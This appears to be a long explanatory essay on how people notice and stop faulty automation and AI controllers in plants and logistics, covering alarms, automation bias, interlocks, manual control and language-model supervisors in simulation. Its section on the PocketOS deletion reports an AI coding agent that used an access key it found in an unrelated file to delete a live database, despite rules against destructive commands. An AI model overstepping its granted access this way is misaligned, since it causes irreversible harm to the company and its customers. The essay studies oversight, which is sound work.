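Wiener added that people need both the power to stop a machine and information in time to use it, because they act on feedback. He compared a paralysed patient, who can't move, with a patient who has locomotor ataxia. The second patient's muscles may be good, but they send no signal about the body's position, so this patient can't stand up either. An operator with a stop button but no display is much like the patient with ataxia.

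Wiener concluded that if a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people can't interfere once it has begun, they had better be sure beforehand that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. He saw the danger in slower machines too. In one of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He wrote that trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever of them is faster.

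Bainbridge offered a more practical rule for process plants. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should do it automatically. Otherwise the response depends on how fast the failure develops:

- When a failure takes only a few seconds and gives no warning, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant.
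- When it develops somewhat more slowly, operators may be able to buy time with responses they have practised until they are automatic. That takes frequent training on a realistic simulator. If there are too many steps for the time available, the plant should perform some of them itself.
- When the operator can leave the process alone for several minutes while working out what is happening, manual shutdown is acceptable.

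"Several minutes" may be optimistic for anything more delicate than a shutdown. Bainbridge also reports that operators running a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone supervising an automatic system may not have that feel, and would have to develop it after the alarm sounds. The operator of the reactor with two hours left has time for this, but an operator with ten minutes left would have to act on very little information.

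Bainbridge and Wiener are both plainly right about the robot arm, since people have to do their work before it moves. Bainbridge's rule is harder to apply to the fruit order. This is the slowest of the four cases, so by her rule a manual response should be more than adequate, yet the last chance to cancel the first order comes 12 days before the warehouse shows anything wrong. The rule works when a failure becomes visible soon after it starts, which is a fair assumption in a plant full of alarms but not in purchasing. Wiener's bottle factory is much more like the fruit order, but his remedy doesn't fully address the problem, because the dairy may have given its software exactly the right purpose and still have a bad forecast. Comparing each day's order with past orders would help more, since it could reveal the excess on the first day, while the planner can still cancel.

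### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and tracking vehicles. The agent wasn't managing a factory, a warehouse or the rental cars, but the incident is well documented and provides real times for most of the terms in the condition above.

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, was working in a test environment when it met a problem with login details. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the data. It searched for an access key and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had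 created the key to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data. A single command deleted the volume, which held the live database and its most recent backups.

The deletion took nine seconds. Crane was at his computer and watched it happen, but he told Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, that he realised something was wrong only when he got texts about systems going down. He could have stopped the agent but didn't have the information to know that he should, as Wiener described. He alerted Railway's managers within ten minutes, which is quick for a person, but the deletion had already finished.

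More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while customers arrived to collect cars.

Railway recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, dates the news to Sunday, while Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reports that Crane confirmed it on Monday, so the recovery came roughly two to three days after the deletion. Railway's chief executive told Leib that his team had restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Most of the delay therefore seems to have been spent establishing that recovery was possible and reaching someone who could arrange it.

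Whether the agent's deletion could be undone depended on how the agent had made it. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that a customer who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it. If a program sent the same instruction directly to Railway's systems, the volume was deleted immediately, with no undo. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, that a deletion made this way was permanent. PocketOS got its data back because Railway also kept disaster backups, which Crane could not see, at another site.

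Wiener's advice about purpose would not have been enough here, because Crane had given the agent a harmless task and its written rules forbade destructive commands that the user hadn't asked for. Bainbridge's rule for the fastest failures is more useful because it calls for protection that needs no human reaction. Railway has since added something close to that by making every deletion wait 48 hours before it becomes final, however the instruction is sent. The agent can still order a deletion in seconds, but people now have time to notice and cancel it.

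This applies only partly to production and logistics. The dairy could hold its fruit orders for a few hours before sending them, which would slightly lengthen the lead time. It couldn't delay an instruction to cool an overheating tank, because the delay itself would cause harm. It also can't restore lost milk from a backup. Even at PocketOS, where backups restored the bookings, customers had already spent a Saturday working without them.

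## Noticing that the system is wrong

Railway now allows 48 hours before a deletion becomes final, but this helps only if somebody notices the deletion in that time. People can miss an error in several ways. A controller may compensate for it so well that the main reading never changes, or the reading may change while nobody is looking. An alarm may be missed among a hundred others. A planner may review a wrong order and approve it because the software produced it.

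### Faults that a good controller hides

Suppose scale builds up on the heating surface of the dairy's fermentation tank, so that the same amount of steam heats the milk a little less each day. The temperature loop responds by opening the steam valve further, and the milk stays at 42 °C. If the heat supplied is proportional to the valve opening, and the surface loses a fraction $r$ of its original capacity each day, a valve that starts at $u_0$ has this opening after $d$ days:

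$$u = \frac{u_0}{1 - rd}$$

If the valve starts 40% open and the loss is 2% a day, the valve is 50% open after ten days, 67% open after 20 and fully open after 30. The temperature chart stays flat during this time. An alarm at 41 °C sounds only after day 30, when the loop can add no more steam and the milk is already cooling.

An alarm on the valve opening would give much more warning. If set at 60%, it would sound on day 17, which is 13 days before the valve runs out of travel. Bainbridge recommended this kind of monitoring, in which the automatic system also looks for unusual movements in its variables. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" and thought computers should not be designed to decline gradually, although engineers counted gradual decline as a strength of human operators. However, a delivery of unusually cold milk could also push the opening past 60%, so the alarm would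 sometimes sound when nothing was wrong.

Ordering software can hide a fault in the same way. Suppose a shop's fridge ruins one pot of yoghurt in ten. Staff throw the ruined pots away, the stock count falls, and the software orders ten pots for every nine that customers buy. A planner would have to compare orders with sales to find the loss, but has little reason to do so while the shelf stays full.

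### Watching, and then listening

Operators may miss a fault even when it shows on a screen. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little changed in what they were watching. She concluded that no person can reliably watch for unlikely faults. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

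Reliable automation makes errors harder to notice, because operators stop watching closely when a system has worked well for a long time. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes an "out-of-the-loop" problem among people who supervise machines that very rarely fail. They become worse at predicting what the machine will do, and when it fails, they may struggle to find the cause and choose the right response. Operators can also lose skill over the years, but their attention can lapse as early as the first uneventful night shift.

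Plants therefore rely on audible alarms. These automate the monitoring, but somebody still has to notice if the alarm system itself stops working. Bainbridge suggested "alarms on alarms", if necessary.

An operator can handle only so many alarms. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the IChemE Safety Centre, a chemical engineering body, draws on industry standards to set a target of about one alarm per ten minutes at each operator's console, and rates more than two in that time as poor. The target is based on an operator needing about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the process start to recover before being ready for the next.

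One alarm every ten minutes makes 144 a day, which is the average recommended by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), whose guide *Alarm Systems* (2024) is now in its fourth edition. Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) set an earlier version of these recommendations beside what plants actually had:

| | EEMUA recommendation | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power | Other industries |
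|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms a day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 900 |
| Alarms standing at any time | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 | 35 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 | 180 |

These counts are at least 15 years old, and plants may have improved since, but the gap was very large. At the peak in the power industry, an alarm sounded every 1.7 seconds. If each alarm had needed ten minutes of attention, ten minutes of alarms at that rate would have given one operator 58 hours of work.

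The IChemE Safety Centre defines an alarm flood as a rate higher than the operator can manage, for example more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and counts the flood as over when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. It recommends that floods take up less than 1% of the time. A daily average can hide them. A console with 44 alarms spread over the day and 100 more in a single ten-minute burst still meets the recommendation of 144 a day.

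Alarm floods come when operators most need the alarms, because one fault can push many measurements past their limits at once. According to the guidance, operators hardly need alarms while a plant is stable, and most alarm systems fail during an upset. Operators then tend to give up on the alarms and look for the cause some other way. If there are too many alarms on ordinary days, operators also stop believing them and get into the habit of ignoring them. The usual first remedy is to find and fix the few alarms that repeat often and needlessly. The dairy's valve alarm could easily become one of them.

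### Bainbridge's monitoring argument

An alarm sounds when a measurement crosses a limit, so it doesn't sound when an optimiser chooses 40.6 °C for a tank that would have made better yoghurt at 42 °C, if both temperatures are within the permitted range. Somebody would have to judge the decision itself, and Bainbridge argued that this could be impossible.

She argues that if engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, taking more factors into account and applying more exact criteria. A person therefore can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge at a "meta-level" whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the company brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for these decisions, nobody has a good reason to prefer the operator's judgement when the operator and the computer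 disagree.

Operators could check the computer by working out every decision themselves. Bainbridge reports an experiment in which people did roughly this, and they performed worse with the computer's help than without it because checking it added to their work. The one way she saw to make detailed monitoring possible was to have the computer decide by methods, and at a speed, that a person can follow, even if other methods work better. Few buyers of an optimiser would accept a slower or less effective system so that operators could check it.

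The argument needs some adjustment for newer systems, because a learned controller or a language model doesn't follow rules that engineers have fully specified. There may be no correct procedure to check it against. The lack of fully specified rules removes her reason for assuming that the computer is better, but it also makes the system's decisions harder to trace.

People can sometimes notice that the system is wrong without repeating its calculation. They can check outcomes, limits and context, much as a restaurant owner can judge a chef without being able to cook. How well this works depends on which of these they check.

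Outcomes are the fairest test, but they arrive late and vary for many reasons. Suppose the dairy normally throws away 3% of its yoghurt, with a daily standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and a poor temperature policy raises the average to 3.25%. The uncertainty in an average over $n$ days is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ points if the days are independent. A manager who wants the increase to be twice that uncertainty has to wait until

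$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 0.5}{0.25}\right)^2 = 16 \text{ days}$$

By then the dairy has made 16 days of slightly worse yoghurt. People who monitor outcomes would notice a large error much sooner, but they are slow to notice small, steady losses.

Software can check limits quickly and without a person. Limits catch an order for 60,000 pots but not an order for 600 that should have been 400. They can also miss harmful combinations of decisions that are each acceptable, as the test in Alhazmi's simulated plant did.

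People can add most by supplying context that the software lacks. If a planner knows that a shop is closed for repairs and the software has no record of it, there is good reason to prefer the planner's order, even if the software is far better at forecasting. Bainbridge's dilemma applies only when the planner and the software have the same information. In Baek and colleagues' ordering game, people with the final say improved on the model, but a planner can't apply such knowledge to thousands of orders without some way of choosing which to look at.

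### Reviewing the exceptions

Most businesses would let the software flag unusual orders and have people review only those. A calculation with invented figures for an imaginary wholesaler shows how much work this leaves.

The wholesaler's system produces 50,000 order lines a night and flags 4% of them, or 2,000. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes

$$\frac{2{,}000 \times 2}{60} \approx 67 \text{ hours}$$

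That is more than eight people can do in an eight-hour shift. If the wholesaler has only three reviewers, each line gets about 43 seconds.

Suppose 500 of the 50,000 lines are wrong and the system flags 300 of those. The other 200 go out unreviewed. The reviewers have to find the 300 wrong lines among 2,000, so 85% of what they look at is fine. Flagging more lines would probably catch more errors, but every extra 1% of lines flagged adds nearly 17 hours of work.

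The figure of 200 unseen errors depends on how well the system detects difficult cases. EDPS warns against assuming that an automated system will hand unusual cases to a person. Even when the system registers high uncertainty, it may carry on unless its designers built in a way to hand the case over. A forecast can also be wrong when the system registers little uncertainty. If a supermarket opens next door to a shop, the software may keep predicting last month's sales with high confidence.

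Reviewers who see only flagged lines can't tell how many errors they are missing. Langer and colleagues list the detection of wrong outputs among the measures of good oversight, but the wholesaler can't calculate its detection rate without checking some unflagged lines. About one in 240 unflagged lines is wrong. If someone checks 100 of them at random every night, which takes over three hours, the chance of finding at least one error is about a third on any night and about 95% over a week. After a few weeks, these checks give a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers are missing, but they correct almost none of them.

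### Automation bias

These calculations assume that reviewers recognise a wrong line when they see it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that doubtful. It can lead people to miss a fault because no alarm sounded (an omission error) or to follow wrong advice (a commission error).

Omission and commission errors seem to need different training. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey put 24 people in charge of a simulated process with an automatic system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults that the system missed, while others only heard that it might fail. The first group later relied less on the alarms and made fewer omission errors. But they were no more careful with the system's diagnoses, and their commission errors did not fall. The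 study was small, but it suggests that practising with faults the system misses won't teach operators to question a wrong diagnosis.

AI advice can also help operators while making them less aware of the plant. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested 47 people in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Some had an AI system that detected abnormal behaviour and recommended procedures and specific values. The system improved performance and reduced workload. The paper's abstract reports that awareness also improved in the scenarios tested, but its introduction warns of possible over-reliance and reduced awareness. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, which tested the same combination of AI methods in a simulated control room, also found better performance and warned that awareness may fall as operators come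 to rely on the guidance. The two studies are too similar to count as independent confirmation.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to the wholesaler's review queue, although its tasks were not industrial. It examined 122 questions that went to people because the AI had low confidence in its answers. The AI was right on 46 and wrong on 76. The more effective form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI got right. On those it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its outputs adopted its answer more often than not. A planner who opens a flagged order and sees the software's quantity already filled in is in much the same position.

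The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. If approving an order takes one click and changing it requires a form, the wholesaler can expect more wrong orders to go through.

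However, people don't always defer to the machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with one from the general public. Participants first identified something themselves, then saw an AI's advice and could change their answer. The rate of automation bias was 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other, and both samples rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Participants may have been protected by having to commit to an answer first, which an ordinary approval screen doesn't require. The experiment also measured only commission errors.

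Expertise and a real stake in the result probably help people notice that a system is wrong. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited them. An experienced planner may do better than the laboratory figures suggest, but experience doesn't fully protect against the bias. EDPS cites an experiment in which wrong AI suggestions significantly reduced the accuracy of 27 radiologists reading 50 mammograms, whatever their level of experience.

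### Whether explanations help

A natural remedy is to give reviewers the system's reasons along with its answer, and the best evidence from a factory is encouraging. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked workers at a Siemens electronics plant to inspect 200 product images each for defects, 9,600 inspections in all. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless product and a quality score from an AI. One group also saw a heatmap marking where the AI located the possible defect.

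Workers with the heatmap overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions, against 86.4% for those with only the score. They also followed its correct predictions more often, 98.6% of the time against 93.5%, and took no longer. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to good and defective products, was 96.3%, slightly above the AI's 95.6% when working alone. Workers with only the score averaged 88.6%, so on average they made the AI's results worse.

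The same researchers ran a similar test with 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays, and heatmaps again raised balanced accuracy, from 79.1% to 83.8%. This time the improvement came from radiologists following the AI's correct predictions more often (82.1% of the time with heatmaps, 72.4% without). Radiologists with heatmaps were less likely to overrule its wrong predictions (50.8% of the time, against 57.7% without).

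Both kinds of mistake matter to the wholesaler, because most of the flagged lines are right and a reviewer can replace them with wrong ones. The table shows the results, rounded to the nearest ten, of applying the four groups' rates to the 2,000 flagged lines, if everyone who overruled a wrong line replaced it with a right one. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because checking orders is a different job from inspecting pictures.

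| Reviewers as accurate as | Wrong lines corrected | Right lines spoiled | Wrong lines afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Factory workers, score only | 260 | 110 | 350 |
| Factory workers with heatmaps | 290 | 20 | 230 |
| Radiologists, score only | 170 | 470 | 800 |
| Radiologists with heatmaps | 150 | 300 | 650 |

Reviewers as accurate as the radiologists would leave more errors than they started with. If $c$ is the share of wrong lines they correct and $s$ the share of right lines they spoil, review reduces the total only when

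$$300c > 1{,}700s$$

People have to be nearly six times as likely to change a wrong line as a right one for their changes to improve the overall result. An explanation that makes people follow the system more can therefore improve the overall result even though they correct fewer of the system's mistakes.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found much the same with 240 people who judged used-car prices. The AI combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the car's specifications, and the researchers made it right 75% of the time whether or not the two agreed. Participants followed the advice more when they could see that the assessments agreed, but seeing a disagreement didn't change their decisions. Written explanations improved accuracy because they made people more likely to follow the AI, which was usually right. They didn't help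 people tell good advice from bad. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI help improved performance and explanations brought no further improvement.

The Siemens workers probably did better because they could test the explanation. The heatmap marked a spot on the product, and the worker could compare it with the same spot on the faultless product. A radiologist who looks at the marked part of a lung may still be unsure whether there is a lesion. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier research in which whether people could verify a claim themselves predicted their reliance better than whether they had an explanation.

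With language models, even the written reasoning may be missing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A planner is better off with a reason that can be checked against something outside the model. For example, if the software doubles a shop's order and gives a street festival on Saturday as the reason, the planner can look up the date, but if the reason is strong demand, the planner can only decide whether to believe it.

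## Stopping a plant, taking manual control and setting fixed limits

An operator who notices that an AI system is wrong still needs a way to change what the plant does. The operator may have an emergency stop, a shutdown procedure, a holding state in which the plant can wait, or a switch that puts a valve under manual control. Engineers can also prepare protections that work when nobody has noticed a problem, such as interlocks, limits on setpoints and simulations that test an action before the plant carries it out. Nearly all of these measures can change only what happens next, so they can't undo the damage if a dairy has already overheated its milk.

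### Emergency stops

The red button on the dairy's filling line cuts the power to the motors, which makes the line harmless because a conveyor without power stays where it is. Someone must be close enough to press the button, and its circuit must bypass the control software, which may be at fault. Stopping the line this way wastes some half-filled pots and requires an hour of cleaning.

A fermentation tank is different, since the bacteria go on souring the milk with or without power. A chemical reactor can even become more dangerous, because a stop that cuts all power also stops the cooling pump while the reaction continues to give off heat. Suppose a reactor holds 2,000 kg of liquid, each kilogram needs 4 kJ to warm by 1 °C, and the reaction releases 100 kW. Without cooling, the temperature rises by

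$$\frac{100}{2{,}000 \times 4} = 0.0125 \text{ °C a second}$$

or 0.75 °C a minute. A margin of 20 °C lasts 27 minutes at most, and probably less, since most reactions speed up as they get hotter.

Engineers therefore have to decide in advance what each piece of equipment should do in an emergency. For example, springs can close the steam valve and open the cooling-water valve when the power fails. A later change to the pipes or the recipe can make these choices wrong. Even a well-designed stop takes the plant rapidly through conditions that seldom occur, which Alhazmi counts among the risks of emergency shutdowns.

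### Interlocks and independent safety systems

An interlock acts without anyone pressing a button. When a sensor detects that a limit has been crossed, fixed logic operates a valve or circuit breaker. This suits the failures for which Bainbridge wanted an automatic response, whatever the expense. An interlock gives up production to protect people and equipment, but it doesn't repair the fault. If engineers set its limit too close to normal operation, it will stop the plant needlessly until somebody is tempted to bypass it. It can also fail unnoticed, because a broken interlock looks the same as a working one that hasn't been triggered.

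On the night of 10 December 2005, a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England was filling with petrol. *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators of major industrial hazards, explains that the tank had a gauge for staff to watch and an independent switch that should have stopped the filling automatically. The gauge stuck and the switch didn't work, so the tank overflowed and the petrol vapour exploded.

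The depot had less protection than it seemed to. A map of the accident's causes from the JRC, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, shows that the level alarms used the signal from the same gauge, so they failed when it stuck. The gauge had stuck before, and staff had started timing the filling with alarm clocks. The gauge's software could also compare the level's movement with the movement an operator had entered as expected, which might have revealed that the reading wasn't changing while the tank filled. But according to a second JRC document, this function doesn't appear to have been set up correctly for the tank that night.

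The switch used no signal from the gauge, but it could fail if staff didn't reset it properly after a test. The *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains that staff test this kind of switch by raising a lever or plate to imitate a full tank, and must then return it to the correct position. The JRC's map lists a switch in the wrong position among the causes, and adds that the company that installed and maintained it didn't understand how its modes worked.

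Testing is still necessary. Suppose a switch breaks once in 20 years on average and staff test it once a year. A broken switch then goes undiscovered for about six months, so the chance that it is out of action at any given moment is roughly

$$\frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{2} = 2.5\%$$

Monthly tests would cut this to 0.2%, if nobody ever left the lever in the wrong place.

Sharing a sensor can cost far more than infrequent testing. Suppose a control system would overfill a tank once a year if nothing stopped it, and a separate interlock fails one time in 100. The tank overflows once a century. Now suppose that a tenth of the control failures come from a sensor that the interlock also uses. The expected number of overflows a year is

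$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.109$$

or one every nine years. Making the interlock ten times more reliable would hardly help, because the shared sensor accounts for nearly all the overflows.

An AI controller can share more than a sensor with the safety system. Both may run on the same computer or rely on the same model of the process, or the AI's login may have permission to change the interlock's limits. In any of these cases, a single fault could make both fail. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners in several other countries, says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control, because they can invent plausible but false information. A float switch responds only to the level of the liquid, so false reports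 from the controller can't affect it.

According to Process Engineering's *Lessons from Buncefield*, the investigators similarly wanted depots to prevent overfilling by independent, automatic means, so that safety wouldn't depend on an operator responding to an alarm. The person who responded at Buncefield was a driver, who smelled petrol and pressed a fire-alarm button after the tank had already overflowed.

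### Orderly shutdowns and safe holding states

In an orderly shutdown, operators or a fixed sequence stop the feed, cool the contents, empty the vessels and flush the pipes. This avoids the sudden changes of an emergency stop, but it needs working pumps and valves, people who know the order of the steps, and often several hours, which the fault may not allow. The plant also loses production until it has restarted, and restarting can take longer than the shutdown. The language models in Alhazmi's study could have ordered an orderly shutdown, but no episode ended with one.

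A holding state is a cheaper compromise. The plant stops producing, or slows to a minimum, but stays warm and under pressure so that it can restart quickly. Refineries call one version "safe park". The name can be misleading, as an accident at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, showed in 2015.

The unit at Torrance broke heavy oil into petrol with a hot powdered catalyst that circulated between a reactor full of hydrocarbons and a regenerator full of air. Exhaust from the regenerator passed through an electrostatic precipitator, a dust filter whose charged plates spark in normal use. On 16 February a machine in the exhaust system began to vibrate and shut down automatically, and the unit went into safe park. *Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (Marsh, 2023) lists the automatic steps: stop the feed, inject steam, close the two catalyst valves and stop the main air blower. Two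 days later, hydrocarbons reached the precipitator and exploded. Four people were hurt, and debris narrowly missed tanks containing highly toxic hydrofluoric acid.

The US Chemical Safety Board's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) describes two barriers that should have kept the hydrocarbons away from the air. One was a plug of catalyst on top of a closed valve. Six years of abrasion had worn the valve so badly that no plug could form, and managers knew on the day of the explosion that the valve was leaking. The only remaining barrier was a flow of steam that kept the pressure in the reactor higher than in the column next to it.

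Escaping steam was getting in the way of workers trying to open the broken machine for repair, so a supervisor cut the steam to about 7,500 pounds an hour, well above the written minimum of 2,000. Staff had used even less, about 6,500, during a similar repair in 2012 without trouble. But the catalyst plug had held then, and in 2015 a leak elsewhere had roughly doubled the pressure in the column. At 7,500 pounds an hour, the reactor pressure fell below the column pressure. No one had calculated whether 2,000 was enough. An operator had asked whether the minimum should be much higher, and a supervisor had replied that the engineers had looked at it.

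The CSB found that ExxonMobil had procedures for entering and leaving safe park, but none for operating the unit while it was there or for deciding when a failed barrier required a full shutdown. Staff also had no direct reading of the two quantities that mattered, the amount of catalyst above the valve and the pressure difference that the steam was supposed to create. They monitored the valve's position and the steam flow instead.

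Staff had reasons to stay in safe park, since restarting from it was quicker and the company believed that a complete shutdown could expose workers to greater hazards. That belief was understandable, but nobody compared those hazards with the danger of relying on one untested barrier while they waited. CSB concludes that staff were probably concentrating on getting the machine running again.

The Torrance accident did not involve AI, but it is relevant because a holding state is a natural fallback for an AI supervisor in difficulty, and Alhazmi proposes one. Such a state needs its own limits and measurements, and a rule for when waiting must end. The refinery's next owner supplied several of these. According to CSB's *Status Change Summary*, the owner wrote a safe-park procedure, confirmed that there was enough steam pressure and made the precipitator switch off whenever the main air blower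 stops.

### Taking manual control

People can often remove the AI from a control loop without taking over the valve. A typical loop can run in three modes. In remote mode, a program supplies the setpoint and the loop moves the valve. In automatic mode, the loop still moves the valve, but an operator supplies the setpoint. In manual mode, the operator sets the valve directly.

If an optimiser lowers the dairy's tank to 38 °C, an operator can switch the loop to automatic and type in 42 °C. This takes little effort, and the loop still compensates for cold milk or falling steam pressure. If the thermometer is faulty, automatic mode won't help, because the loop would respond to a false reading. The operator then has to switch to manual mode, find another way to measure the milk's temperature, and keep adjusting the valve. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors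 and their own senses.

Switching to manual control can itself disturb the process. If the control loop has the valve 67% open and the manual setting is still at last month's 40%, the valve jumps to 40% as soon as the operator takes over. Control systems usually prevent this by copying the current position into the manual setting. They need a similar precaution when switching back to automatic, because the loop may have kept calculating in the background and built up a large correction for an error it couldn't fix while the valve was under manual control.

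Manual mode also takes up the operator's attention. One person can look after a valve or two by hand, but not the hundreds in a large plant. A loop put in manual for a good reason may also stay there long afterwards. Alhazmi, drawing on earlier studies of the same simulated plant, notes that operators often leave advanced control loops in manual during routine operation, so he used a plant without them as his baseline. The simulated plant shut down in 15 of 39 episodes with only the basic loops running, but never with the advanced loops on.

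CISA advises plants to make sure any process run by AI can return to conventional automation or manual control. It also tells buyers to agree with suppliers on when AI features can be disabled, and to keep the ability to disable them in the operator's hands. Otherwise, the operator may only be able to turn off AI built into a device by turning off the device itself.

### Limits on setpoints

A fixed limit corrects the AI's output before it affects the process. If the optimiser outputs a setpoint of 55 °C and the permitted range is 38 to 45 °C, the limiter can either send 45 °C or reject the new setpoint and keep the old one. Keeping the old one is probably safer when the new setpoint looks like a fault, because 45 °C is still the hottest setting allowed. A limiter can also restrict how much a setpoint changes at once and how soon it can change again. Alhazmi's limiter did both and allowed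 at most 12 decisions in 48 hours.

Fixed limits take few resources to put in place, but they can prevent only the errors that engineers thought of. Staff at Torrance kept to the fixed minimum steam flow, but it failed because the number was not based on a calculation and because steam flow was only an indirect guide to the pressure difference. A limit that suits normal production can also be wrong for a holding state.

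Separate limits can also permit a bad combination. Pasteurised milk usually spends 15 seconds at 72 °C. Suppose the dairy's milk passes through a heated tube that holds 20 litres. At 4,800 litres an hour it stays in the tube for

$$\frac{20}{4{,}800 / 3{,}600} = 15 \text{ seconds}$$

At 6,000 litres an hour, milk stays in the holding tube for only 12 seconds instead of the full 15. A minimum temperature of 72 °C and a maximum flow of 6,000 litres an hour may each look reasonable, but together they allow through milk that hasn't been held long enough. The limiter therefore has to check temperature and flow together.

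### Simulating an action first

Some combinations of operating conditions are too complicated to write down as limits. Engineers can instead copy the current state of the plant into a simulator, apply the proposed action and simulate the next few hours. If the simulated plant crosses a limit, the system does not send the command to the real plant. This needs an accurate model, a good estimate of the present state and enough time to run the simulation.

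*From Detection to Action* used such a check on recovery plans that language models wrote for faulty equipment. If a plan failed the check, software sent the model the reason and prompted it for another. If no acceptable plan arrived in time, a conventional safety system took over. In tests on two simulated units, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs with a mixing unit and in 28 of 30 with a reactor, taking between half a minute and a minute on average.

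The older GPT-4o-mini managed 51 and 23. It did worst when the reactor's cooling valve was stuck almost closed, succeeding in four runs out of ten. Explaining the rejections to it didn't turn any of the other six runs into a success. The check could stop its bad plans but couldn't supply a good one. *From Detection to Action* also points out that the simulator can test an action only against faults that engineers have already modelled. It couldn't test a response to a new kind of fault, which may be the kind that most needs correction.

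### Language models in charge of a simulated plant

Alhazmi's study, published in August 2026, shows most fully what these protections do when a language model has real authority over a process. The plant was the Tennessee Eastman process, in which a reactor, a separator, a compressor and a stripper (a vessel that removes leftover ingredients from the product) share a recycled stream. A change in one can therefore reach another hours later. The models could choose only from a prepared set of actions, such as changing a setpoint or switching on a ready-made control loop.

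Alhazmi tested four model configurations in 13 scenarios, each lasting 48 simulated hours. In five, the basic loops were enough on their own, so the right decision was to leave the plant alone. In another five, the basic loops let the reactor pressure rise until the interlock stopped the plant, although full conventional control could prevent this. The last three required product grades that the basic loops couldn't reach. Running each scenario with three different patterns of measurement noise gave 39 episodes per configuration.

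He ran the same episodes with conventional control and with a set of nine scripted rules. The rules had the same information, options and checks as the language models, so the comparison shows how much the models' reasoning added.

| Supervisor | Episodes without an emergency shutdown, of 39 | Episodes with needless intervention, of 15 | Final diagnosis correct | Average output, m³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
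| None (basic loops only) | 24 | 0 | – | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 39 | 0 | – | 1,123 |
| Scripted rules | 39 | 4 | 8% | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high effort | 39 | 9 | 67% | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low effort | 38 | 7 | 69% | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 12 | 38% | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 12 | 64% | 1,058 |

The language models rescued nearly every episode that the basic loops would have lost. Conventional control did too, and it produced more and never interfered without cause. But engineers had tuned it for this particular plant, an advantage it might not have at a new one.

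The models were much better than the rules at finding the cause of a problem, but this made little difference to whether the plant kept running. In a separate test without language models, switching on one ready-made set of override loops prevented a shutdown in all 64 scenarios. A supervisor could be wrong about the fault and still choose an option that worked. The models' record is therefore partly due to the engineers who prepared their options.

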